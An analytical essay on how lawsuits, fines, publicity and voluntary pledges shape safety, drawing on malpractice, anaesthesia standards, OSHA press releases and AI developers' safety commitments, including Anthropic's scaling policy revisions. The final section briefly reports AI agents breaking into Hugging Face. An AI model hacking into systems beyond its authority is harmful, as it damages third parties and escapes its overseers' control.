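| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Military and civilian hospitals differ in more than whether active-duty patients can sue, so comparing those patients' care in the two would not isolate the effect of lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber measured the other differences using patients who could sue in either place, such as family members. Suppose active-duty patients received 8 per cent less care in military hospitals than in civilian ones, and family members 3 per cent less. The other differences between the hospitals would account for 3 percentage points of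 the active-duty gap, and immunity from lawsuits would account for the remaining 5.

Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of 15 military hospitals, some of which became clinics, between 2003 and 2013. The closures pushed some active-duty patients into civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. In an appendix, Frakes and Gruber report that the intensity of their care in the affected areas then rose by 3 to 4 per cent relative to that of other patients.

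Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5 per cent. Patients who couldn't sue had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). The size of the effect on care is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 2 to 4 per cent for conditions that patients could not easily put off treating to as much as 13 per cent in some versions of the analysis that included patients of all ages.

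Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm from the reduction in care. Deaths and unplanned readmissions were no more common among patients who couldn't sue. But active-duty patients are unusually healthy, and only 0.47 per cent of patients in the whole sample died within 90 days, so the study could have missed a small effect.

The extra tests therefore seem to have protected doctors more than patients. An AI developer that fears lawsuits might similarly run tests that would impress a jury but reveal little about its model. However, doctors at military hospitals treated both kinds of patient, so any hospital-wide precaution protected everyone. The study therefore shows how caution varies between patients, but would largely miss improvements in a hospital's equipment or routines.

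### Anaesthetists study their own lawsuits

Anaesthetists made improvements of that kind in the 1980s. Malpractice suits had multiplied since the mid-1970s, and anaesthesia accidents led to some of the largest payments. The accidents were also hard to hide, because a healthy patient might come in for routine surgery and leave with brain damage. In 1982 a national television programme warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia.

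At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the faculty but accounted for more than 12 per cent of malpractice payouts (Eichhorn, 2020, *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*). Harvard insured itself against malpractice, and its insurer asked whether anaesthetists could have prevented the worst accidents (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987, *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*). Eichhorn chaired the committee that investigated this question and read the files of closed claims. In a PSQH letter, *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, a committee member recalled that the most important common problem was inadequate monitoring of the patient.

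The committee wrote mandatory monitoring standards in 1985 and published them in 1986. It had expected resistance but met none, according to the published abstract. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar standards for the whole profession that October. Anaesthetists had to stay in the room throughout the operation, which some had not been doing. They also had to check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, display the heart's electrical activity continuously, and use an alarm that sounded if a ventilator disconnected.

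Serious claims soon became rarer. *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) reports that one Massachusetts insurer received 27 major claims over oxygen deprivation in the 18 months to December 1986 and none in 1988. Harvard anaesthetists' premiums fell by 66 per cent between 1986 and 1991. Harvard's insurer had charged them five times the rate for the lowest-risk doctors, and reduced this to three times. This ratio is better evidence than the premiums themselves, because it excludes changes that affected all doctors.

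Patients kept suing, but apparently over less serious injuries. In the 1970s, anaesthesia accounted for about 3.5 per cent of malpractice claims nationally and 11 per cent of their cost. By 1989, at the insurer St. Paul, it still accounted for 3.5 per cent of claims but only 3.6 per cent of their cost.

New equipment could explain much of the improvement. The pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, was coming into wider use in early 1986. So was the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath and can show that a breathing tube is in the wrong place. The ASA at first only encouraged anaesthetists to use these devices, then made the oximeter compulsory in 1989. Serious claims fell before that requirement, but many hospitals had already bought the devices, so the dates don't show whether the equipment caused the drop.

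Pierce gave much of the credit to the standards and the monitors, but also mentioned better training and more qualified practitioners, and called the causes "hotly debated". APSF's *ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity* reported that another anaesthetist, Cheney, thought the publicity around the standards had done more than the standards themselves. Nobody ran a controlled trial, and Eichhorn argues that leaving a control group unmonitored would have been unethical.

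Lawsuits also gave hospitals a reason to buy monitors, and by 1990 some insurers offered discounts to anaesthetists who used them and followed the standards (Turpin, 1990, *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*). The evidence is strongest that liability helped by directing attention. Harvard used the payouts to identify which specialty had a problem and the files to find out what it was. This worked because the insurer had many similar accidents to study. An insurer of frontier AI developers would have few past claims to learn from, and a single catastrophe could cost more than the developer was able to pay.

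### Michigan admits its errors

Most medical errors are easier to hide than an anaesthesia accident, so hospitals have more to gain from silence. Until July 2001 the University of Michigan's health system sent most claims to a defence lawyer and decided later whether to settle. It then started a programme of investigating claims first. When it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation; otherwise it explained why it had found none and fought the claim. By February 2003 it had linked the programme to its safety work, and it also looked for injuries through reports from staff and patients.

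*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared monthly averages from before the programme began with those from after it was fully running.

| Monthly average | Before July 2001 | After February 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
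| Other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in lawsuits, but it could explain the fall in other claims. The median time to resolve a claim also fell from 1.36 years to 0.95.

The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan at the time. A 1994 state law had also capped some damages and required patients to give six months' notice before suing. But the health system's claims rate had been flat until the programme began, and its costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39 per cent below its actuaries' forecast. The programme may well have reduced costs, but Kachalia and colleagues draw the safer conclusion that it didn't increase them.

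The health system also paid fewer people, about 32 a year compared with 53 before. The drop would be good news if fewer patients had been injured or if an honest explanation had satisfied them, but bad news if some injured patients had received nothing. The study could not establish which had happened.

Staff reported 2,660 incidents to the health system's risk managers in the year before the programme and 15,650 in 2008. But the number had already risen from 360 in 1998, and it grew fastest in 2005, several years after the launch. As with confidential aviation reports, more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

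The programme probably made it easier for doctors to be candid by protecting them individually. The health system usually settled in its own name, so its doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. An AI developer could similarly accept liability as a company and protect engineers who report faults.

Later studies used comparison groups. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and nothing got worse at any of them. *Study Finds Hospital Communication-and-Resolution Programs Do Not Expand Liability Risk* (Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2018) reports that total liability costs did not change significantly. These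 benefits are much smaller than the Michigan figures suggest. *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (Lesaca, 2026) reports a better result at a Tennessee hospital, where claims fell by 42 per cent relative to the rest of the state.

Another Massachusetts study followed 989 injuries and other adverse events between 2013 and 2015. Only 5 per cent led to claims or lawsuits, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*. About three-quarters didn't qualify for compensation because the hospital judged the care acceptable. The median payment was $75,000, compared with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice suits.

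These payments came from different kinds of case, but they give a rough idea of why hospitals stay silent. If a hospital says nothing after a negligent injury and has a one-in-7.6 chance of paying $225,000, its expected cost is about $30,000, compared with $75,000 for making an offer. On payments alone, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of losing a lawsuit is above one in three. Lower legal fees and fewer future accidents would narrow the gap, but a hospital that disclosed errors patients would never have discovered might still lose money. A hospital's sense of duty therefore matters most where the threat of a lawsuit is weakest. Outside pressure has recently increased, because hospitals are now asked under a federal safety measure to attest that they have such a programme (Betsy Lehman Center's *Communication, resolution and apology programs gain momentum*).

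### Apologies without compensation

By 2020, 39 states had apology laws, which stop patients from using certain statements as evidence in court. Most protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened". If a doctor adds "because I gave you the wrong drug", patients in most states can still use that admission as evidence.

Legislators passed apology laws in the hope that apologies would discourage patients from suing. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found in 2019 that the laws increased malpractice risk overall. They made little difference to surgeons, but claims against other doctors were 46 per cent more likely to become lawsuits (Advisory Board, 2019), and the average payment also rose.

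An apology may tell patients about an error they hadn't suspected. This would explain the difference between the two groups of doctors, since patients can more easily connect an injury with an operation than with a missed diagnosis. In Michigan, the hospital told patients that something had gone wrong, investigated, and offered compensation where it was at fault. Under an apology law, patients may learn only that something went wrong, and have to sue for an investigation and compensation.

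More lawsuits are not necessarily a bad result. If most negligently injured patients never claim, an apology that prompts a justified claim brings doctors' liability closer to the harm they cause, but the claim also gives other doctors a reason to keep quiet about their mistakes.

### Can a safety promise be used in court?

Harvard's anaesthetists deliberately called their rules "standards of care" instead of recommendations. No legislature had passed these rules or the ASA's version, but Eichhorn believes that anyone who wilfully broke the ASA's version and injured a patient was certain to lose a lawsuit, and that this gave reluctant colleagues a reason to comply.

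A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the doctor failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. American courts generally let juries consider voluntary standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but do not treat them as conclusive. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a student lost part of a leg after treatment for a fracture. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the jury to consider the hospital's own bylaws and its accrediting body's standards.

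A company can also set itself stricter rules than the law requires. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors they could treat the store's manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court overturned the verdict because a company's own rules may demand more than ordinary care. It reasoned that companies should be able to follow best practices without turning them into legal obligations.

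A plaintiff could therefore use an AI developer's safety framework against it. If the developer had promised a test and skipped it, the framework would help show that the developer knew about the precaution and considered it practical. The developer could reply that the test went beyond reasonable care. Courts have not yet settled how much weight such frameworks deserve, but they may do so in the suits against OpenAI.

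This gives companies a reason to promise less, and something similar may have happened in anaesthesia. Eichhorn thinks the ASA is very unlikely to write new detailed standards, partly because of the legal consequences, though this is one participant's explanation. The ASA now prefers "practice parameters", although some argue that plaintiffs' lawyers treat these as standards anyway. It has still strengthened its original standards several times. Liability seems to have made the profession more reluctant to make new commitments but not to have caused it to abandon old ones.

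Vague promises give a company only limited protection from lawsuits, because a court can find it negligent even if it broke no promise. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. An AI developer with no written commitment to test for a well-known danger could face the same argument.

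The body that writes a weak standard may also be liable. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed a duty of care to a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion. One reason was that blood banks followed the association's standards. A California appeals court rejected such a duty in a similar case three years later. If AI developers set up a joint standards body, its liability could therefore depend on the state where an injured person sued.

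## Workplace inspections, fines and press releases

An American worker hurt on the job usually can't sue the employer and instead claims on the employer's insurance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts are mostly responsible for punishing unsafe employers. For some years OSHA publicised its largest fines but not slightly smaller ones, which allowed an economist to measure how much bad publicity adds to a fine's effect.

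OSHA inspects some workplaces after an accident or complaint, and others as part of planned inspections of dangerous industries. Inspectors set the fine for each violation based on the employer's size, the number of workers exposed and the likelihood of a severe accident. The average inspection between 2009 and 2012 led to about $4,600 in fines, according to Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*. The National Safety Council's *Work Injury Costs* estimates that in 2024 an injury that needed medical attention cost $48,000 and a death cost $1.54 million, though workers and insurers bear much of that.

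Inspectors visited fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces in 2016, so the expected fine for an average workplace was only about $43 a year. Enforcement weakened further in 2025, when OSHA carried out 20 per cent fewer inspections and issued 42 per cent fewer fines for severe violations, according to data released by six senators and reported by Insurance Journal (2026).

### Random inspections in California

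If small penalties crowd out employers' own concern for safety, inspections backed by such fines should do little good. Comparing inspected workplaces with others is a poor test of this, because inspectors go where people have been getting hurt, and those workplaces tend to improve even if inspections do nothing. A factory that usually has five injuries a year might have ten in an unlucky year and be inspected as a result. It would probably go back to about five whatever the inspector did.

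California's regulator avoided both problems by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) described to Congress his study with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson of inspections from 1996 to 2006. They compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 uninspected firms of similar size in the same industries and regions. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees.

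Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted for at least five years. Inspections didn't seem to put firms out of business. Of the inspected firms, 4.4 per cent didn't survive until 2006, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, and the difference could be chance. Sales didn't change measurably either, but the margin of error was more than 8 per cent in each direction, so the study could have missed a moderate fall in sales.

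The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as only moderate. The regulator had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms could have been selected, so they had to find similar firms for comparison. Injuries followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

The same three economists later studied a federal inspection lottery covering 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces and found a smaller benefit. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the work, reports that inspected workplaces had about 4 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100. Within the next three years, OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the workplaces that had lost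 the lottery, so the true effect may be somewhat larger.

Together, the studies suggest that inspections do modest good even when the fines are small, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the fines. In California, injury claims had averaged about $25,000 a year per firm, so a 26 per cent drop saved employers and their insurers roughly $6,600 a year, more than OSHA's average fine. Some employers may have overlooked precautions that would have paid for themselves, and learned of them only from an inspector.

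### What one press release did

Starting in May 2009, OSHA's headquarters had its regional offices issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. About 1 per cent of inspections reached the threshold. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Georgia's regional office already followed this rule in April 2009, when OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville $73,275. The local paper ran the story the same day, with details such as the plant's missing guardrails.

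Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold as a natural experiment. An employer with a $41,000 fine is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 fine, but is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. If workplaces near the first employer become safer than workplaces near the second, publicity is the likely reason. The comparison only works if nobody can control which side of the threshold a fine falls on. OSHA had not announced the threshold, and fines did not bunch just below it.

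The offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a release by only 26 percentage points. When a fine crossed the threshold, inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per visit at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. Johnson divided 0.45 by 0.26 to estimate the effect of an actual release, and got about 1.7 fewer violations. Workplaces near employers just below the threshold averaged 2.4 violations, so a release cut violations by an estimated 73 per cent.

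The improvement lasted for the three years that Johnson followed and did not extend to other industries. Before 2009, it appeared only in the two regions that already used the $40,000 rule, so Johnson probably did not mistake some other effect of a fine this size for an effect of publicity.

Serious accidents also became rarer. Crossing the threshold led to 0.13 fewer inspections after a death or multiple hospitalisation among nearby workplaces over three years, a drop of 47 per cent. The size of this drop is probably overestimated, though its direction is more believable. Dividing 0.13 by 0.26, as Johnson did for violations, gives 0.5 fewer accidents per press release, but the average was less than 0.3 to begin with.

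In the published paper, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA made about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles, and violations were 30 per cent lower. Earlier research had found that an inspection cuts violations at the same workplace's next inspection by up to 48 per cent. On these rounded figures, one release had the same effect as about 311 × 30/48 = 194 inspections, close to the published 210.

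The estimate of 210 leaves out any effect that an ordinary inspection has on neighbouring workplaces. Fines against one paper mill made other mills in the state more careful, and if OSHA's unpublicised inspections have a similar effect, 210 is too high. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that he doubted a press release could have such a wide effect, because too many other things affect safety. The comparison around the threshold accounts for most of them. Foulke also expected any effect to be short-lived, which doesn't fit the three years of results.

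### Workers, unions and customers

Publicity worked only where workers could use it. A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at nearby workplaces in areas where unions were more common than the median, but made no significant difference in areas where they were less common. Johnson found the same split between states without and with right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. Nearby employers improved whether or not their own staff had a union, perhaps because those without one wanted to avoid giving staff a reason to form one.

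Johnson concludes that employers feared costly demands from workers. But union members can complain to OSHA, and about a fifth of inspections begin with a complaint, so a strong union also makes a fine more likely. Employers who read about a large fine might instead have become more afraid of being fined themselves.

Two of Johnson's results count against the idea that press releases mainly taught employers what OSHA punishes. If they had, neighbouring employers would have improved most on the violations a release described, but they improved at least as much on other rules. The publicised employers also improved more than employers with nearly identical fines and no publicity, although both groups already knew how OSHA had treated them. That comparison used a small sample, and Johnson calls it suggestive.

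A flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its safety violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The school also reports that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about appearing in a release than about being fined. David Michaels, who headed OSHA from 2009 to 2017, recalled that DuPont's chief executive came to see him after a 2015 release about four deaths at a Texas plant. The proposed fines of $273,000 were trivial for DuPont. These are anecdotes, some from officials who favoured the policy, but they fit Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that legal and social sanctions reinforce each other when people mainly want to avoid stigma.

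The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that local news coverage made the press releases more effective, and that the decline of unions and local newspapers might make them less so.

### Fewer injuries or fewer records?

Employers keep the injury logs that OSHA uses to decide where to inspect. The federal lottery selected from workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, so an employer could reduce its chance of entering the draw by recording fewer injuries. OSHA also exempts some employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections through schemes such as the Voluntary Protection Programs, which admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. Its members' low rates are therefore weak evidence that the scheme prevents injuries, as Levine pointed out. An employer could also qualify by keeping poor records.

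In the late 1980s, OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. If the true rate stayed the same, those plants had been recording fewer than half of their injuries. The fines punished employers for leaving injuries out, so the increase probably reflects more accurate records rather than work that had become twice as dangerous.

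Bonuses for low injury rates could do the reverse. If a whole team loses its bonus when somebody reports a sprained wrist, the injured worker has a strong reason to keep quiet. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimated that 22 per cent of American manufacturers had such bonuses in 2010, and that almost 70 per cent had systems for disciplining workers who behaved unsafely. Experts told GAO that the bonuses may discourage reporting, but only two of the studies GAO found tested this, and neither found a link. The concern is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly professional opinion.

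Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that an average of 59 per cent of establishments failed to submit their required yearly reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA could not tell which establishments had to file, so it could not remind them or effectively penalise them.

The California researchers used workers' compensation claims, which inspectors don't check, instead of the logs. Their results also suggest that employers were not just suppressing claims. The total cost of claims fell much further than their number, and the average claim became about 18 per cent cheaper. Suppression should have had the opposite effect, because minor injuries are the easiest to hide. Johnson used inspectors' findings and accidents too serious to conceal easily.

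### Would publicity work without the fine?

Every release in Johnson's study announced a fine, and employers just below the threshold for a release had paid almost as much. The study therefore measures what publicity adds to a large fine, and can't show what publicity would do alone. Formal notices without fines had no detectable effect on the paper mills, but this is only weak evidence about publicity alone, because regulators had not sent those notices to the newspapers.

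The fine probably made the publicity more persuasive, even though employers could afford it. An inspector had found specific violations and fined the employer for them, which gave reporters a story and readers some reason to believe it. The size of the fine also determined which employers OSHA publicised. Foulke objected that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty would get no press release, and asked whether that employer or one with a large enough fine to get a release had the bigger safety problem. When OSHA issues fewer large fines, as it did in 2025, it also has fewer to publicise.

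Publicity can therefore make up for low fines much better than for missing inspections. A government can also easily withdraw it. The first Trump administration discontinued the policy, according to Johnson, although OSHA's *News Releases* show that the agency was still naming employers in mid-2026.

### An AI counterpart

OSHA's inspectors check employers in the same industry against the same rules, so a manager who reads about a nearby employer's fine can see how it applies to their own workplace. An AI regulator would need similarly comparable findings, such as whether each developer ran a required test before release. Outside groups already score AI companies' conduct, but a score based on published policies is weaker evidence than an inspector's finding.

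The audience would also be different. Construction workers care about a missing guardrail because they might fall. An AI developer's engineers are not especially exposed to the harm their model might do, and many own shares that could lose value if they complained. But they can find other jobs easily, which gives them bargaining power even without a union. Business customers could switch to another developer, as Starbucks switched suppliers, if the alternative was about as good and they cared about the violation.

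A regulator would also need information from sources other than the developer, or the most candid company would get the worst press. OSHA can inspect workplaces, and insurers keep separate records of injuries. The closest equivalents for AI would be inspectors with access to a developer's internal test results, and reports from its staff and customers.

A regulator with only a few companies to oversee would find it harder to keep a publicity threshold secret. Once the companies' lawyers worked out that a $1 million fine brought a press release, the companies would have good reason to settle for $950,000.

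## AI developers' pledges that carried no penalty

Between 2023 and 2026, frontier AI developers made several sets of safety promises that no regulator could fine them for breaking, though an injured person could still have cited a broken promise in a lawsuit. If penalties were the main thing that weakens voluntary commitments, developers should have kept these promises fairly well.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

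In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, to pay outsiders who found flaws, and to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House did not set up a way to check whether they kept them.

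At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. It scores 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

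The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst, with 4, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores on individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
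| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Far fewer could show that they had kept promises customers would not notice.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on model-weight security, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators and two others can have met only one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent.

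Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed about themselves, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure, so a company that scored zero for securing its weights may still have guarded them. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Other scores are probably too generous. Companies that made no pictures or sound got credit for labelling them, and a company could earn a point for a helpful step even if it was also doing something that undermined it. The study therefore measures visible compliance, and it can't show how the companies would have behaved if they had promised nothing.

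According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured but gave the team only 1 to 2 per cent.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

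Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards that models would need at each level of capability. Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The policy always included an exception, though many readers took it as a firm promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version, in October 2024, it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

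On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the language that implied a pause. The new version also separated the safeguards Anthropic would maintain regardless of what its competitors did from those it now only recommended for the whole industry.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards aren't ready | Implied commitment, with an exception | No general commitment |
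| Existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | Commitment | Commitment, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft of weights by hostile states | Commitment for more capable models | Recommendation for the industry |
| A written case that AI able to automate research is acceptably safe | Commitment, starting at the level of a junior researcher | Recommendation for the industry, at a higher threshold |
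| Reports on the overall risk from its models | No such report | Commitment, every three to six months |

Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two conditional promises to delay. Both apply only to models that could replace the company's whole research staff or that contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its close competitors have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to weaken its safeguards.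 Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He wanted to change this one partly because competitors would not match a pause. Anthropic also describes this collective action problem in the policy, arguing that if one developer stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It says this had not yet happened but looked likely.

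Karnofsky doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer mutual restraint but can't trust the others to keep to it. In his view, some companies close to the frontier would welcome a competitor's pause as an opportunity. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma should want regulation that binds all of them, much as a fine helped Colombian villagers who wanted to cooperate, but a company that expects to gain from the race would lobby against such regulation.

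Karnofsky also thought some of the goals were out of reach. The old policy implied that Anthropic would protect its weights from state-backed thieves once its models reached the next levels of capability. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance the models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's products severely enough to have a similar effect.

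Anthropic's earlier promise to make its models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons had worked better. Keeping it required work from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky doubts that the company would have managed it without something like the policy. No regulator was threatening a fine. Staff knew that the promise was public and that leadership supported it, so anyone who endangered it had to explain why. This is some evidence that reputation and internal pressure can make a promise effective, though the account comes from Karnofsky, who advised on carrying out the policy.

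### A penalty that Anthropic imposed on itself

Karnofsky's third reason concerned how Anthropic judged its own models. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy could have required it to stop developing and deploying models. Karnofsky felt that staff were under enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think that Anthropic had made an unreasonable call.

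This risk of concealment came from a private penalty. Anthropic had set the penalty itself, and its own staff decided whether the evidence triggered it.

The pressure can distort a decision without anyone lying. Suppose a company loses 20 units if it fails to declare a dangerous model, and 10 if it declares a model dangerous, because it must then pause. It does better to declare only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above one in two. If declaring requires only a report and some extra safeguards, and the company loses just 2 units by doing so, it does better to declare whenever the chance is above one in ten. The company would therefore declare a model with a one-in-four chance of being dangerous under the second policy but not under the first.

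Evidence about the risks of AI models is often uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had acted early, when doing so required safeguards that it was able to put in place.

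Anthropic had also made those safeguards easier to achieve. In the same month, according to its policy's changelog, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It explained that such theft made little difference to the particular risks involved. That may be right, but the company narrowed its promise just as it had to keep it. This was more than seven months before California's SB 53 took effect.

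Version 3.0 resembles the immunity that aviation regulators offer pilots in one way: it allows Anthropic to admit a serious risk without triggering a pause. But a pilot's report goes to somebody outside the airline. Anthropic writes its own risk reports, and the policy requires an outside review only if the models are extremely capable and the company has removed important information from the public version, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Immunity also doesn't allow a pilot to repeat the error, whereas Anthropic can continue after reporting that industry-wide risk is high and explaining why it is going ahead. Its board and the trust must approve such a decision if it depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

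### What critics made of the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more favourable after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind its competitors, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the third, partly because the second would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the new reports, which cover some models used only internally, and note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

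They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator's attention, while keeping it would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. A report that admits an unacceptable risk and justifies deployment is unlikely to draw that scrutiny or move governments. Karnofsky answers that, in the current political climate, a company that paused alone would look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit. No leading developer has paused alone, so both sides are guessing about what would happen.

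Some other critics argued that the promise had been stronger than Anthropic now suggested, while others complained that the company had let people believe it was more binding than it was. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but thinks people should judge a revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. That would be easier if outsiders could see the evidence behind the revision, but as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

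Williams and Freund's suggestion that Anthropic could have promised more on its own is harder to answer. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. Neither would have reduced its lead much. Williams and Freund also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

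There is no good evidence that a legal penalty caused Anthropic's revision. SB 53 had come into force eight weeks before version 3.0, which might suggest that Anthropic was protecting itself from fines, but neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky gives this as a reason. Their silence proves little, because companies don't always disclose legal motives. However, Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, months before California passed the law, and Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework.

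### Two pledges from late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They signed it after a series of security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, to hire outside auditors, and to have an independent board committee review their progress.

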